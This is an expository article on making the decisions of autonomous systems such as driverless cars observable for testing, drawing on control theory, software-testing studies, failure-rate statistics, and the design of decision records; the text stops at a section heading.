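# Transparency and observability of decision-making in autonomous systems as a requirement for testing

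## What does it mean to observe a machine's decision?

An autonomous system selects its own actions based on what it senses or reads, without step-by-step human control. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, some military drones, and software agents that work through tasks on a computer. Before people rely on such a system, they put it through test and evaluation, running it under planned conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. The system's observability is the degree to which a person can determine its internal states and choices from its outputs and records. Observability matters to testers because an action alone often fits several very different explanations of how the system chose it.

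Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a report for the US Department of Defense, break a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. Perception turns raw signals into a description of the surroundings, for example that there is an object, that it is about 12 metres away and that it is a dog. Reasoning draws conclusions from that description, such as where the dog will be in two seconds. Selection picks a course of action. They write "select" rather than "decide" for the last stage because software makes decisions in the earlier stages too, beginning with whether a flicker in the sensor data is an object. They concede that some AI designs, and people much of the time, do not separate the stages cleanly.

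Suppose a driverless car meets a cyclist crossing an unlit road at night and does not brake. The detector may have missed the cyclist or labelled the shape as a drifting plastic bag. It may have detected the cyclist correctly, but the prediction software wrongly calculated that the cyclist would be clear of the lane by the time the car arrived. Or detection and prediction may both have been right, but the planning software still selected "continue" because its designers had set a high threshold for emergency braking to avoid constant false stops. (Sparrow and colleagues give a similar list for the 2018 collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, though they wrote before investigators had finished their work.) A faulty camera could also be the cause, but that fault lies outside the decision-making. These cases look identical from the roadside, yet the decision-making failures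 need very different repairs, such as more night-time training images, a better model of how cyclists move, or a different braking threshold.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a later report from the same institute, sorts machine decisions into setting goals, defining the current situation and choosing the next action. It recommends doing this for each task, since a system may make one kind of decision and leave the others to people. Goals are easy to overlook in the perceive-reason-select scheme. If the car continued because its priorities ranked a smooth ride above caution, the planner may have worked correctly toward the wrong goal.

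### Kalman's rank condition

The word "observability" comes from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes by feedback. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Rudolf Kalman defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict its future behaviour. Outputs are quantities one can measure directly; his examples for a car are its speed, read from the speedometer, and its position, which a person can see. A system is completely observable if one can compute every number in its state exactly from outputs measured over a finite time.

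For linear systems there is a simple test. Write the state as a list of n numbers, x, which changes according to dx/dt = Ax, and write the measurement as y = Cx, where A and C are fixed matrices. (Any known input has a known effect, which the engineer can subtract.) A record of y over time also gives its rates of change, and each of them is a further equation about the unknown starting state x(0):

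- y(0) = C x(0)
- the first derivative of y at time 0 = CA x(0)
- the second derivative of y at time 0 = CA² x(0), and so on.

Stacking C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The equations have exactly one solution for x(0) if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives an equivalent condition. Taking more derivatives does not help, because every higher power of A is a linear combination of the lower ones. If the rank is less than n, the matrix has a nonzero null space, the set of changes to the state that leave the output unchanged. Lecture notes from Stanford identify this space with the remaining ambiguity in x(0).

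Yadav (2016), in *Output feedback control, Observability and Observer design*, works through the simplest nontrivial case, an object moving along a line. Its state is (position, velocity). With no force acting, position changes at a rate equal to velocity and velocity stays constant, so the matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

If we measure position, then C = (1, 0) and CA = (0, 1). These two rows are independent, so the rank is 2. This matches common sense, since subtracting two position readings taken a second apart gives the velocity.

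If the sensor measures velocity instead, then C = (0, 1), CA = (0, 0), and the rank is 1. Two cars travelling at a constant 15 metres a second, one at the start of a bridge and the other 400 metres along it, produce identical speedometer traces however long the recording runs. Adding up the speed gives the distance covered since the recording began, but not the starting position.

So a longer record does not make up for recording the wrong signal. Testing the night-time car with only a log of brake commands is roughly like looking for the bridge on a speedometer trace. The sampling rate can matter too. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an oscillating particle whose position is measured at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, the velocity has no effect on any reading and the system becomes unobservable, although the same sensor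 would have been enough at another rate.

A quantity can be observable without having its own sensor. Knowing A lets engineers build an observer, a running copy of the system's equations that they continually correct using the gap between predicted and actual measurements. In Yadav's simulation, the observer starts with both numbers wrong and receives only position, but has both nearly right after about two seconds.

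Kalman's 1963 paper also includes a result directly relevant to black-box tests, which use only inputs and outward behaviour. Experiments that apply inputs to a linear system at rest and record its outputs identify only the part of the system that the inputs can influence and the outputs reflect. They give no information about the rest, however many trials are run. His example is a circuit containing an inductor and a capacitor with carefully matched values. When the circuit starts from rest, the current into it follows the applied voltage just as it would in a plain resistor, so nobody could tell the two apart by measuring at the terminals, even though magnetic flux and electric charge build up and drain away inside the circuit.

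### The software tester's version

Software engineers borrowed the term and changed its meaning. In *Testability of Software Components*, Freedman (1991) calls a component observable if the same input always produces the same output. His simplest example of a component that fails this test is a function that multiplies its input by a global variable, which other parts of the program can change. Given an input of 3, the function returns 0 when the variable is 0 and 6 when the variable is 2. A tester who does not know about the variable sees two contradictory results and has no way to choose between them.

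Freedman makes the component observable by turning the hidden value into an explicit input, and measures the work involved by counting how many such inputs a component needs. Chip designers do something similar in scan design, which the engineering society IEEE describes as linking a circuit's one-bit memory cells into chains so that a tester can shift out the contents of every cell. Freedman warns, though, that the modified component the tester examines may differ from the one that goes into use.

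Many practitioners use "observability" more loosely. Teaching material from TU Delft treats it as how easily a tester can check whether a system behaved as expected. This definition is closer to what people who test autonomous systems usually want, but it has no formula.

### Where the analogy fails for learned systems

Kalman's rank condition holds for linear systems, and neural networks are nonlinear, so a bigger version of his matrix is not enough for a large neural network. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear case, but Hermann and Krener (1977) later took up the same questions for nonlinear systems in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*. Nonlinearity is a real obstacle, but there is a deeper one.

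An engineer with access to a neural network's software can copy out every intermediate number the network computes between camera image and output. In Kalman's terms, the whole state is measured, so the system is trivially observable. The tester may still have no idea whether the network registered a cyclist, because none of those millions of numbers necessarily stands for "cyclist". Kalman dealt with a different problem, in which some of the numbers were missing but their meaning was known.

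Freedman's definition is no better here. A frozen image classifier that returns the same label for the same image passes his test, but passing does not show what in the image produced the label. Both definitions also leave out causes. Even a complete and readable state does not show which part of it determined whether the system braked or continued.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that to separate flawed perception from flawed reasoning, testers also need the output of the perception stage in a form that people can interpret and compare with what was really on the road. The system's world model, the store of information about its surroundings that the later stages use, will typically look nothing like a person's, and translating it into human terms may be hard. So for autonomous systems, observability is better treated as a matter of degree than as the yes-or-no property that Kalman defined.

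### Designs that are easier or harder to observe

How much translation a system needs depends largely on how it was designed. Porter and colleagues place designs on two scales. The first runs from symbolic to sub-symbolic. A symbolic component works on content that has a meaning for people, such as a rule to brake if an object's predicted path crosses the lane within three seconds. A sub-symbolic component, such as a neural network, spreads its processing over many numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. The second scale runs from modular designs, in which the output of one process is the input to the next, to monolithic ones, in which all the inputs enter together and all the possible outputs emerge together. Symbolic systems tend to be modular and neural ones monolithic, but mixtures are common. For example, a car might use a neural detector that passes a labelled list of objects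 to a planner made of written rules.

In that car, the list is the obvious thing to record. If the list from the crucial second contains no cyclist, the fault lies in perception. If it contains a cyclist but the predicted path wrongly shows the cyclist clear of the lane, the fault lies in prediction. If the path is right and no brake command follows, the fault lies in selection. Records at two handovers, from perception to prediction and from prediction to selection, are therefore enough to locate the fault. US defence testers call the built-in means of making such records cognitive instrumentation. If a single network that turns camera pixels directly into steering and braking replaces the whole chain, there is no list to record, and it is not clear that "did it detect the cyclist?" has a definite answer.

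Porter and colleagues report that, in general, more modular and symbolic systems are easier to test, while developers often find less modular and symbolic ones easier to optimise. That seems right, with some reservations. Written rules are no longer easy to check once there are many of them, because someone must still judge whether they cover every situation the system will meet. Testers can use a record of what passes between modules to find the faulty module, but the record doesn't explain the fault. A detector that misses cyclists at night may have a poor algorithm, or it may have learned from too few pictures of cyclists at night, and Sparrow and colleagues expect testers to need experiments to tell which. They also point out that a world model can be correct but inadequate. A car that bases its braking on wheel traction alone may do badly on ice because its model leaves out temperature,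 even though every entry in its log would be true.

### Observability and its neighbours

Writers on this subject also use several other terms, often interchangeably. Distinguishing them helps because a system can have one of these properties without having another.

| Term | Meaning | In the cyclist case |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A person can determine internal states and choices from outputs and records | The stored object list settles whether the detector registered the cyclist |
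| Transparency | A particular person receives information about how the system decides, in a form that person can use | A display shows the safety driver what the car has detected |
| Explainability | Someone can obtain an account of why the system acted as it did | "No braking, because the predicted path cleared the lane" |
| Traceability | Linked records lead from input to action | An engineer follows one camera frame through to the brake command |
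| Auditability | An outsider can check the records, and the process behind them, against a standard | An investigator confirms that the log is complete and the software version is the approved one |

A car can store gigabytes of exact internal data without being transparent to anyone. It can also produce a fluent explanation that is wrong, so explainability does not guarantee observability. These terms are not used consistently. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) cites one framework that lists explainability separately from transparency and another that lists it separately from auditability, but its own scheme combines explainability and transparency into a single category, defined as the ease with which a regulator can deal with the system. A related property, diagnosability, is whether recorded events identify every fault of a given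 kind within a bounded delay.

What an observer needs to see depends largely on who they are. A tester of the night-time car needs the sensor data that reached the detector, the world model before, during and after the crossing, and an independent measurement of where the cyclist really was. The tester has days to work through this data, so its volume is not a great problem. The operator has seconds, and needs to know what the car is doing, what it will do next and whether to take over. Extra detail can be more than a person can process in that time. Porter and colleagues add the officials who decide whether to buy a system, who mainly need to know whether it works well in the conditions where they need it.

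An auditor arrives later, often from outside, and has to be able to rely on records that someone else made. The system's own data are only part of what the auditor needs. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend transparency to assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system. They want a written argument that runs from the main claim through smaller claims to evidence, so that a third party can challenge any step.

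### Developmental and operational testing

Testers' needs also change over the life of a project. Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. Sparrow and colleagues describe it as traditionally a matter of finding the right physical measurements, such as speed or response time. Operational testers make a more qualitative judgment about whether the system is effective and suitable for its intended use. For the car, a developmental team might send a dummy cyclist across a closed track at different light levels and read the detector's output each time. An operational team would want to know how the car handles night traffic on the roads where it will be used, with the people who will supervise it there.

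Once the development team has found the faulty stage, it has to work out what kind of shortfall it has found. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish faults that a better design would remove, trade-offs where improving one thing makes another worse, and limits that nobody can fix with the available sensors. They give the example of a radar that detects targets by their motion. If it misses fast-moving targets, it has a fault. Slow targets involve a trade-off, because a lower detection threshold catches more of them but raises more false alarms. Stationary targets may be impossible to tell from the background, which is a limit of the sensor. A detector that misses cyclists in the dark could have any of these three problems, and the brake log would look the same in each case.

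Sparrow and colleagues expect limits on space, weight and power to restrict the recording equipment that military systems can carry. If engineers remove the recorders before operational testing, Freedman's warning applies: the operational testers receive a system that is harder to observe and, strictly speaking, different from the one their colleagues examined.

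## Why is watching what the system does not enough to test it?

Watching what the system does is enough to test many machines. Anti-lock brakes decide whether to pump by comparing one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold, and Sparrow and colleagues see no new testing problem in them. Black-box tests, which observe only behaviour, become difficult when a system meets more kinds of situation than anyone can try, when its failures are rare but severe, or when engineers have to repair a failure rather than just count it. Critics object that such tests need too many trials, that the results may not carry over to untried situations, and that a bad result gives little information about its cause. The last objection is the hardest to answer, while the first is partly answered by crash statistics from large driverless fleets.

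### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system completes n trials without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since a system that fails rarely will often get through n trials by luck. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

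- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations of a new kind without a death can be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 10%, but cannot rule out a rate of 5%.

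To show that a system fails no more than once in a million trials, a tester therefore needs about 3 million trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no other failures. Even a system ten times better than required, which fails once in ten million trials, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million.

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours in daylight on major highways. To show this, if each hour counts as a trial, a single car would have to drive for 3 million hours without an accident, which is 342 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need just over a year, but Leahy and colleagues point out that unverified cars would be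 on the road while the data accumulate. Engineers of conventional systems avoid this problem by working out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be for the whole system to meet the target, which already involves looking at the parts.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli similarly found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that classical statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing when lives depend on the software. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become less frequent as programmers fix bugs, did not solve this problem.

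Engineers still put things into service whose failure rates are too low to measure by trials. Sparrow and colleagues mention military systems containing explosives, for which analysts first establish that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. This can work because people understand fairly well what makes explosives go off.

Knowledge from outside the trials can replace many of them. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the trial results with a prior, the analyst's earlier beliefs expressed as probabilities. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to a million clean trials, 2 million new ones are enough for the one-in-a-million bound. They also warn that priors meant to express no opinion can lead to conflicting conclusions. After n clean trials, for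 example, a uniform prior implies an expected failure rate of about 1/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, implies about half that. So the analyst needs real prior knowledge, and for a decision component much of it would have to be about how the component decides.

Even 3 million clean trials support the bound only if the trials are independent, with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists these conditions. Autonomous systems often don't meet the first and last. Cars running the same software may all fail together in the same snowstorm, and Sparrow and colleagues expect machines that share a design and training to share their failure modes too. Any software update may also change the probability of failure.

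The mix of situations is a bigger problem. A failure rate is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. Suppose a car handles everything well except an unlit cyclist emerging from behind a parked lorry, where it always fails. If this happens once in ten million trips in the test city, the car has about a 74% chance of completing 3 million trips there without a failure, and the tester could then truthfully report a failure rate below one in a million. That limit applies only to the test city's traffic. If the same situation occurs once in ten thousand trips in the next city, the car will fail there at a hundred times the reported limit.

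Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers could sample situations in the right proportions, because for autonomous systems they are unlikely to know those proportions. This is true even when nobody is trying to make the system fail. An enemy, or a prankster with a traffic cone, will seek out the situations the system handles worst.

### The car at the cliff

Since nobody can test every situation, testers have to generalise from the ones they try. Porter and colleagues compare this with flight testing. Test pilots measure an aircraft at points near the edges of its safe range, and aerodynamic theory lets them infer that it will be safe between those points. Much the same theory applies to the next aircraft. No such theory covers an autonomous system's decisions, and two cars that behave identically on a test track may be relying on different information. Porter and colleagues conclude that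 testers need a decision model, an account of which information causes the system to choose as it does.

People already have a mental model of how simple devices work. They know that a pressure mine reacts to weight, so they can predict without a trial that it will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A sentinel robot that shoots approaching enemies has a similar task, but its testers can't predict its mistakes until they know how it recognises an enemy and judges distance.

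Their best example is a self-driving car that has learned to find the edge of the road. In many places the edge coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb, a pavement or a bank. If developers train and test the car only in those places, it may learn to detect the rise instead, yet appear to detect the edge perfectly. Such a car would drive off a cliff, because there is no rise at the edge.

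Porter and colleagues argue that the car behaved consistently throughout, checking for a rise at both the kerb and the cliff. They therefore object to treating its behaviour at the cliff as a sudden breakdown, although many people who test military systems look for such "discontinuities", places where performance drops from good to bad. The testers were wrong about which information the car was using, and testing it at more kerbs would not have corrected them, because "detects the edge" and "detects a rise" predict the same behaviour at every kerb. To tell the two apart, testers need places where the predictions differ, such as a flat verge or a speed hump in the middle of the lane.

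This is why Porter and colleagues tell testers to look for unpredicted behaviour, and to let an unpredicted good result lower their confidence as much as a bad one. Suppose the testers decide that the car relies on the rise and predict that it will leave the road at a flat grass verge, but it stays on. This shows that the car uses some other cue, perhaps the change in colour from asphalt to grass, and the testers no longer know what it will do on a road covered in snow. Bad behaviour that testers can predict may be less of a problem, because operators can plan around it, for example by keeping a car that cannot detect cliffs off mountain roads.

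The argument is persuasive, but it does not quite show that testers need to look inside the system. Once someone suspects that the car relies on a rise, testers can check this from outside with a flat verge on a closed track, and Porter and colleagues themselves accept models that testers build by varying inputs and recording outputs. Thinking of the rise in the first place is harder, because the car could be relying on any of thousands of cues. A view of its internal processing can suggest which ones to test before the car is driven near a cliff.

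The argument also goes too far if applied to averages. A large random sample of trips can be used to estimate how the system will perform on further trips on the same roads, without a model of how it makes decisions. Pollsters similarly predict elections without knowing why people vote as they do. A decision model becomes necessary when the roads change, or when the question is about a particular situation that the sample rarely or never included.

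### One missed cue, five causes

A tester who has found a failure has to work out what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues describe an operator who watches a radar display while software alerts, or "cues", the operator to threats. The operator keeps missing one type of threat. They list five possible reasons, and each would leave different evidence inside the system:

| What went wrong | Evidence that would show it |
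|---|---|
| The radar does not detect the threat | The radar data contain no usable signal from it |
| Perception misclassifies it | The signal is there, but the world model lists it as something harmless |
| Reasoning concludes that no alert is appropriate | The classification is right, and the next record reads "no alert needed" |
| The system chooses a poor way to alert the operator | The software decided to alert, but showed only a small icon in a crowded corner |
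| The operator does not notice | A clear alert appeared, and the operator did not respond |

All five look the same from the outside, and several may be true at once. Once engineers find the right row, they must still ask, as Sparrow and colleagues note, whether the cause was a coding error, the wrong algorithm, unsuitable training data, a badly designed display or poor operator training.

They list several kinds of error that instruments inside the system must be able to tell apart, including flawed perception, poor reasoning, and bad choices. A bad choice conflicts with the mission's goals even though the system's understanding of the world is complete and correct. To tell a bad choice from poor reasoning, testers must compare what the system had concluded with what it should have concluded before they look at what it did.

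A world model can also be correct but incomplete, like that of the car that ignores temperature on ice. Sometimes the model has the information, but it is too coarse. Knowing that it has rained within the last week is less useful to a braking system than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour. Fixing such gaps might require another sensor, so it is better to find them early.

Bad algorithms and bad training data are especially hard to tell apart when the event is rare. A developer with few examples of, say, cyclists at night will often repeat them in the training set until they are about as numerous as the examples without cyclists. The software may then learn the peculiarities of those few cyclists. Developers normally check for this with cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Sparrow and colleagues warn that this check has limited value here because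 the repeated examples make all the test sets look alike.

A machine and its operator can fail together even when each makes a sensible choice. If there are two good ways to deal with a threat, for example, the machine may pursue one while the operator pursues the other. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, compare this with a football team, where it can be very hard to say which player's behaviour lost the match. They expect diagnosis without access to internal states to be "slow at best and impossible at worst".

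Porter and colleagues explain why it is hard for testers to find the cause of a failure by repeating it under controlled conditions. A tester might note "cyclist, night, unlit road, light rain", but two occasions that fit this description can differ in thousands of pixel values, and the system may react to the difference. Software that always gives the same output for exactly the same input will then look random to someone working from the notes. At the very least, testers need the exact inputs that the system received, and only the system can record those.

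Developers need to diagnose successes as well as failures, because a sound strategy will sometimes fail and a foolish one will sometimes succeed, as Porter and colleagues observe. If developers cannot tell the two kinds of strategy apart, they may respond to an unlucky failure by retraining the system on more data, which might not fix the failure and might spoil behaviour that had been reliable.

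Failures in automated driving can be slow to diagnose. *Revolutionizing Validation and Verification* (Eris and Wagner, 2025) describes teams of software engineers, quality staff and AI developers who often spend hours or even days on log files after a car swerves off the road, unsure whether the error lies in the hardware, the software, their integration or the simulator. The paper proposes a tool that would trace the failure through the car's internal data and explain it in words.

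In their worked example, an emergency brake engages 300 milliseconds late. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, has misclassified an object with 80% confidence, while the camera has classified it correctly with 90% confidence. The software that combines the two favours the lidar because its designers wanted fewer false alarms in city traffic. The car ends up one metre from the vehicle ahead instead of the expected two. A tester at the roadside would see only late braking and might well replace the lidar. A tester who could see the internal values could trace the delay to the rule for combining sensors, which reflects a deliberate trade-off.

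The example is invented, though, and the tool is only planned. Eris and Wagner intend to measure whether it saves diagnostic time, but have no results yet. The plan includes a chatbot that explains test results to engineers, and a caution from Haugh and colleagues applies to it. They welcome systems that report their own reasons, but point out that testers must then check those reports too, which still requires measurements of what happened inside the system.

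### How faults stay hidden

So far the tester has at least seen a failure. Many faults produce none during testing, even when the tests run the faulty code. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, breaks the path from fault to failure into three probabilities:

- execution: the test runs the faulty section of the program
- infection: the section changes the program's internal data
- propagation: the changed data affect the output.

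Suppose tests run a faulty line 10% of the time, it corrupts the data in 10% of those runs, and the corruption reaches the output in 1% of those. On average, one test in 10,000 will then fail visibly. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A tester who could check the data just after the faulty line would need about 300 tests for the same chance.

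Infection without propagation can occur in a car when its detector labels a cyclist as a plastic bag. The wrong label corrupts the car's world model, but if the car was about to stop at a red light anyway, the error doesn't change its behavior, and the test counts as a pass.

*Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013), by Whalen, Gay and colleagues, examines this problem, which they call masking, in aircraft software. Before such software can fly, its makers must show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. For the most critical programs, the standard is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. It requires tests to show that each true-or-false condition in a logical expression can by itself change the expression's result, but it does not require that result to reach an output.

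They illustrate the gap with a two-line program. The first line computes an internal value, "A or B". The second computes the output, "internal value and C". Now suppose a programmer mistakenly writes "A and B" in the first line:

| A, B, C | Internal value: correct / faulty | Output: correct / faulty |
|---|---|---|
| true, false, false | true / **false** | false / false |
| false, true, false | true / **false** | false / false |
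| false, false, true | false / false | false / false |
| true, true, true | true / true | true / true |

These four tests satisfy MC/DC, and the output is right every time. Whenever the internal value is wrong, C is false, so the error doesn't reach the output. A tester who could read the internal value would catch the fault on the first test. A tester who saw only the output could also catch it, by trying A true, B false and C true.

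There are therefore two remedies, to read the internal values or to choose tests that push errors through to the output. Whalen and colleagues compared them on five programs: two parts of a cockpit display manager, the lateral and vertical logic of a flight guidance system, and the controller of a microwave oven. They seeded each program with 250 small faults, such as a wrong operator, and discarded those that made no difference to its behaviour. They generated ten sets of tests for ordinary MC/DC and ten for a stricter "observable" version, which requires a path along which nothing masks the condition's effect on an output. The table gives the median share of faults that the tests caught when the programs were written as many short steps:

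| Program | MC/DC tests, outputs only | Same tests, all variables | Observable tests, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 3% | 86% | 91% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 77% | 92% | 96% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 55% | 96% | 95% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 41% | 86% | 98% |
| Microwave oven | 59% | 89% | 93% |

The first two columns of results clearly show the value of internal data, because the programs, faults and tests are the same in both and only what the tester can read differs. In part 1 of the cockpit display, the tests triggered most of the faults, but 97% of the faults never showed in an output.

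In the last column, however, testers who saw only outputs did just as well or better with stricter tests. For part 1 of the display, the stricter set had 236 tests instead of 26, so some of the gain may have come from running more tests. But for lateral guidance the stricter set was slightly smaller, 47 tests against 51, and still caught 95% of the faults instead of 55%. Whalen and colleagues needed the program's code to design the stricter tests, because they had to work out where one part of the program would mask the effect of another, so these were not fully black-box tests.

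How the programmer structures the code also affects how many faults the tests catch. When Whalen and colleagues rewrote part 1 of the display with fewer, longer expressions, without changing what the program did, ordinary MC/DC tests caught 82% of the faults from the outputs alone, up from 3%. It is uncomfortable that a safety standard's power to find faults depends so much on programming style.

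A later, larger study is less favourable to checking outputs alone. In *Ensuring the Observability of Structural Test Obligations*, Meng, Gay and Whalen added forty open-source programs to the original five, including a model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and seeded each with up to about 500 faults. On the forty new programs, ordinary MC/DC tests caught an average of 57% of the faults from the outputs and 88% when the testers could read every variable. The stricter tests raised the outputs-only figure to 65%, recovering about 8 of the 31 percentage points lost by not reading the internal variables.

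The stricter tests were significantly better than ordinary ones on 55% of the new programs and significantly worse on 5%. They did worst where long or complicated paths to the output made it hard to find suitable tests. On the docking program, the observable version of a simpler coverage rule met far fewer of its own requirements than the ordinary version did, and so caught fewer faults. Generating the tests also took longer, though usually by seconds or minutes. *Efficient Observability-based Test Generation by Dynamic Symbolic Execution* (You, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reduce this time by building each test one step at a time, starting from the program's actual state and looking for inputs that carry the effect a little closer to an output. On seven avionics and medical programs, this was much faster than searching for a whole test at once, and the tests caught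 more faults.

To check every variable, someone must work out in advance what each one should contain at each step, which Meng and colleagues consider unrealistic in most projects. This is a serious obstacle for autonomous systems. Every variable in the small control programs used in these experiments has a definite correct value, but a number deep inside a neural network has none that anyone could write down. The closest equivalent is to check the points where the data does have a meaning, such as the list of objects that a detector passes to a planner. There is no reason to expect the experiments' percentages to carry over, but masking can occur in any chain of steps where later steps don't always use the results of earlier ones, and every driverless car has such a chain.

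### What crash statistics can establish

The best objection to these arguments is that people mostly want to know whether a system is safe, and with enough use, outcomes can show that. Passengers ride with human taxi drivers without examining how their brains make decisions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes comparisons between its crash rates and those of human drivers, and reports fewer injury crashes per mile.

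A simplified calculation shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose human drivers in some city have one injury crash per million miles, and a driverless fleet has ten over 50 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. The 95% upper bound on the fleet's expected number of crashes is about 17, so its true rate is at most about a third of the human rate. This calculation requires no decision model or internal records. Hidden faults don't invalidate the result, because any injury crashes they caused over those miles are already counted.

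The result depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If the fleet has had none in 50 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of six per 100 million, which is six times the human rate. The fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. It can therefore have excellent evidence about injuries, which are more common, and almost none about deaths. It seems reasonable to infer that fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but this relies on an assumption about how the car fails that the crash count cannot confirm.

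The evidence also applies only to the conditions in which the fleet drove. If the taxis work in sunny cities and stay off motorways, the figures for human drivers must come from similar roads for the comparison to be fair. A company that expands to a snowy city can still use its experience, but its earlier statistics don't show how well the taxis will drive there.

A fleet is likely to go through many software releases while it accumulates tens of millions of miles, and its crash rate is an average over all of them. If the latest release has driven 2 million miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on its own injury crash rate is 1.5 per million miles, worse than the human rate in this example. The long record is still good evidence that the company has so far known how to build and check its releases, which is a reason to trust the next one. But that is confidence in the company, and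 most of its checking probably relies on internal data.

Outcome statistics work best for large fleets that do the same job many times under stable conditions, with software that changes slowly and a fair standard for comparison. They also work for some software agents, such as one that sorts invoices, because every invoice is a trial and a clerk can check a random sample. Porter and colleagues likewise think that current methods are adequate for systems like autopilots, which only choose the next action toward a goal that people have set, because success at the task is a good measure of those choices. Outcome statistics work badly for a weapon that sees little use before a war and then faces an enemy who is trying to fool it. They also come late, because the first driverless taxi had to go onto the street before there were any miles to count. If the results are bad, engineers still have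 to find out what went wrong.

Porter and colleagues suggest a way to gather evidence earlier, modelled on the training of hospital doctors. The system starts with its least risky tasks, under supervision. In riskier situations it records what it would have done without acting, and its supervisors give it more freedom as the record improves. A car with a person at the wheel could log each time it would have braked, and testers could compare the log with what the driver did and what happened next. These are performance statistics of a sort, but nobody could collect them by watching the car, because it never acted on those choices.

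## What should a decision record contain, and how is it captured?

A decision record is a time-stamped entry of what a decision component received, concluded and selected. A car that logs each time it would have braked is keeping a simple one. Testers can use that log to count how often the car and its driver disagreed, but to find out why, they need more fields, and they need to link the entries into a trace from input to action. Published lists of fields generally include what the system detected and what it did. They differ mainly in how much of the reasoning in between to keep.

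### A record of one choice

Suppose the driverless car is travelling at 15 metres a second when it detects a cyclist crossing 45 metres ahead. The car will reach the cyclist's path in 3 seconds. The cyclist has 6 metres to go at 2.5 metres a second, so the prediction software expects the lane to be clear in 2.4 seconds, and the planner continues. Then the cyclist slows down for a pothole and the car hits the bicycle. A full record of the choice could look like this (the figures are invented):

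| Field | Entry | What a tester can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Image taken 21:14:07.32, choice made 21:14:07.45 | The order of events, and any delay |
| Software and model version | Planner 8.2, detector 41, braking threshold 10% | Which software to rerun or repair |
| Inputs | Camera frame 88214, lidar sweep 29405 | What reached the detector |
| Detected objects | Cyclist, 45 m ahead, crossing at 2.5 m/s, confidence 71% | Perception |
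| Prediction | Lane clear in 2.4 s, 4% chance of collision | Prediction |
| Options considered | Continue, slow gently, brake hard, with a score for each | Whether the planner ever considered braking |
| Reason for the choice | 4% is below the 10% threshold | Selection |
| Command | Hold 15 m/s | What the planner asked the car to do |
| Result | Speed 15 m/s, collision at 21:14:10.32 | Whether the car obeyed, and what happened |

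Entries in the time field can be inconsistent because a car contains several computers, each with its own clock. If the brake controller's clock runs 200 milliseconds behind the camera's, the log can show the car braking before it detected anything. The same problem arises on test tracks, where each vehicle has its own clock. *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), from the South-East Asian car safety rating programme ASEAN NCAP, requires at least 100 readings a second and uses GPS time to synchronise the test car with its target.

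Each entry should carry the identifiers of the entries it used, because accurate times alone are not enough to build a trace. A camera may produce 30 images a second while the planner makes 10 decisions, so the planner often works from an object list that is one or two images old. An analyst who matches entries by time could pair a decision with a newer list that the planner never received.

The version field has to cover settings as well as code. An engineer can raise the braking threshold from 5% to 10% in a configuration file without changing the planner's code, and the car will then brake less often under the same version number. Maps and sensor calibrations can also change while the code stays the same.

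Detectors usually discard candidates below a confidence cut-off. If the cut-off is 50% and the detector gives a cyclist 45%, the final list is empty, just as it would be if the detector had found nothing. Lowering the cut-off might fix the first failure but not the second. A good record therefore keeps candidates that fell just below the cut-off, along with any competing label such as "plastic bag".

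"Reason for the choice" is the hardest field to fill. For a written rule, the software can store the rule and the values that triggered it. For a planner that scores its options, it can store the scores. A single neural network that turns pixels into steering commands has no such rule or scores to store. Software could generate a sentence explaining the choice, but testers would have to check whether it is accurate. The same is true of the written reasoning in a software agent's transcript.

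### Building the recorder in

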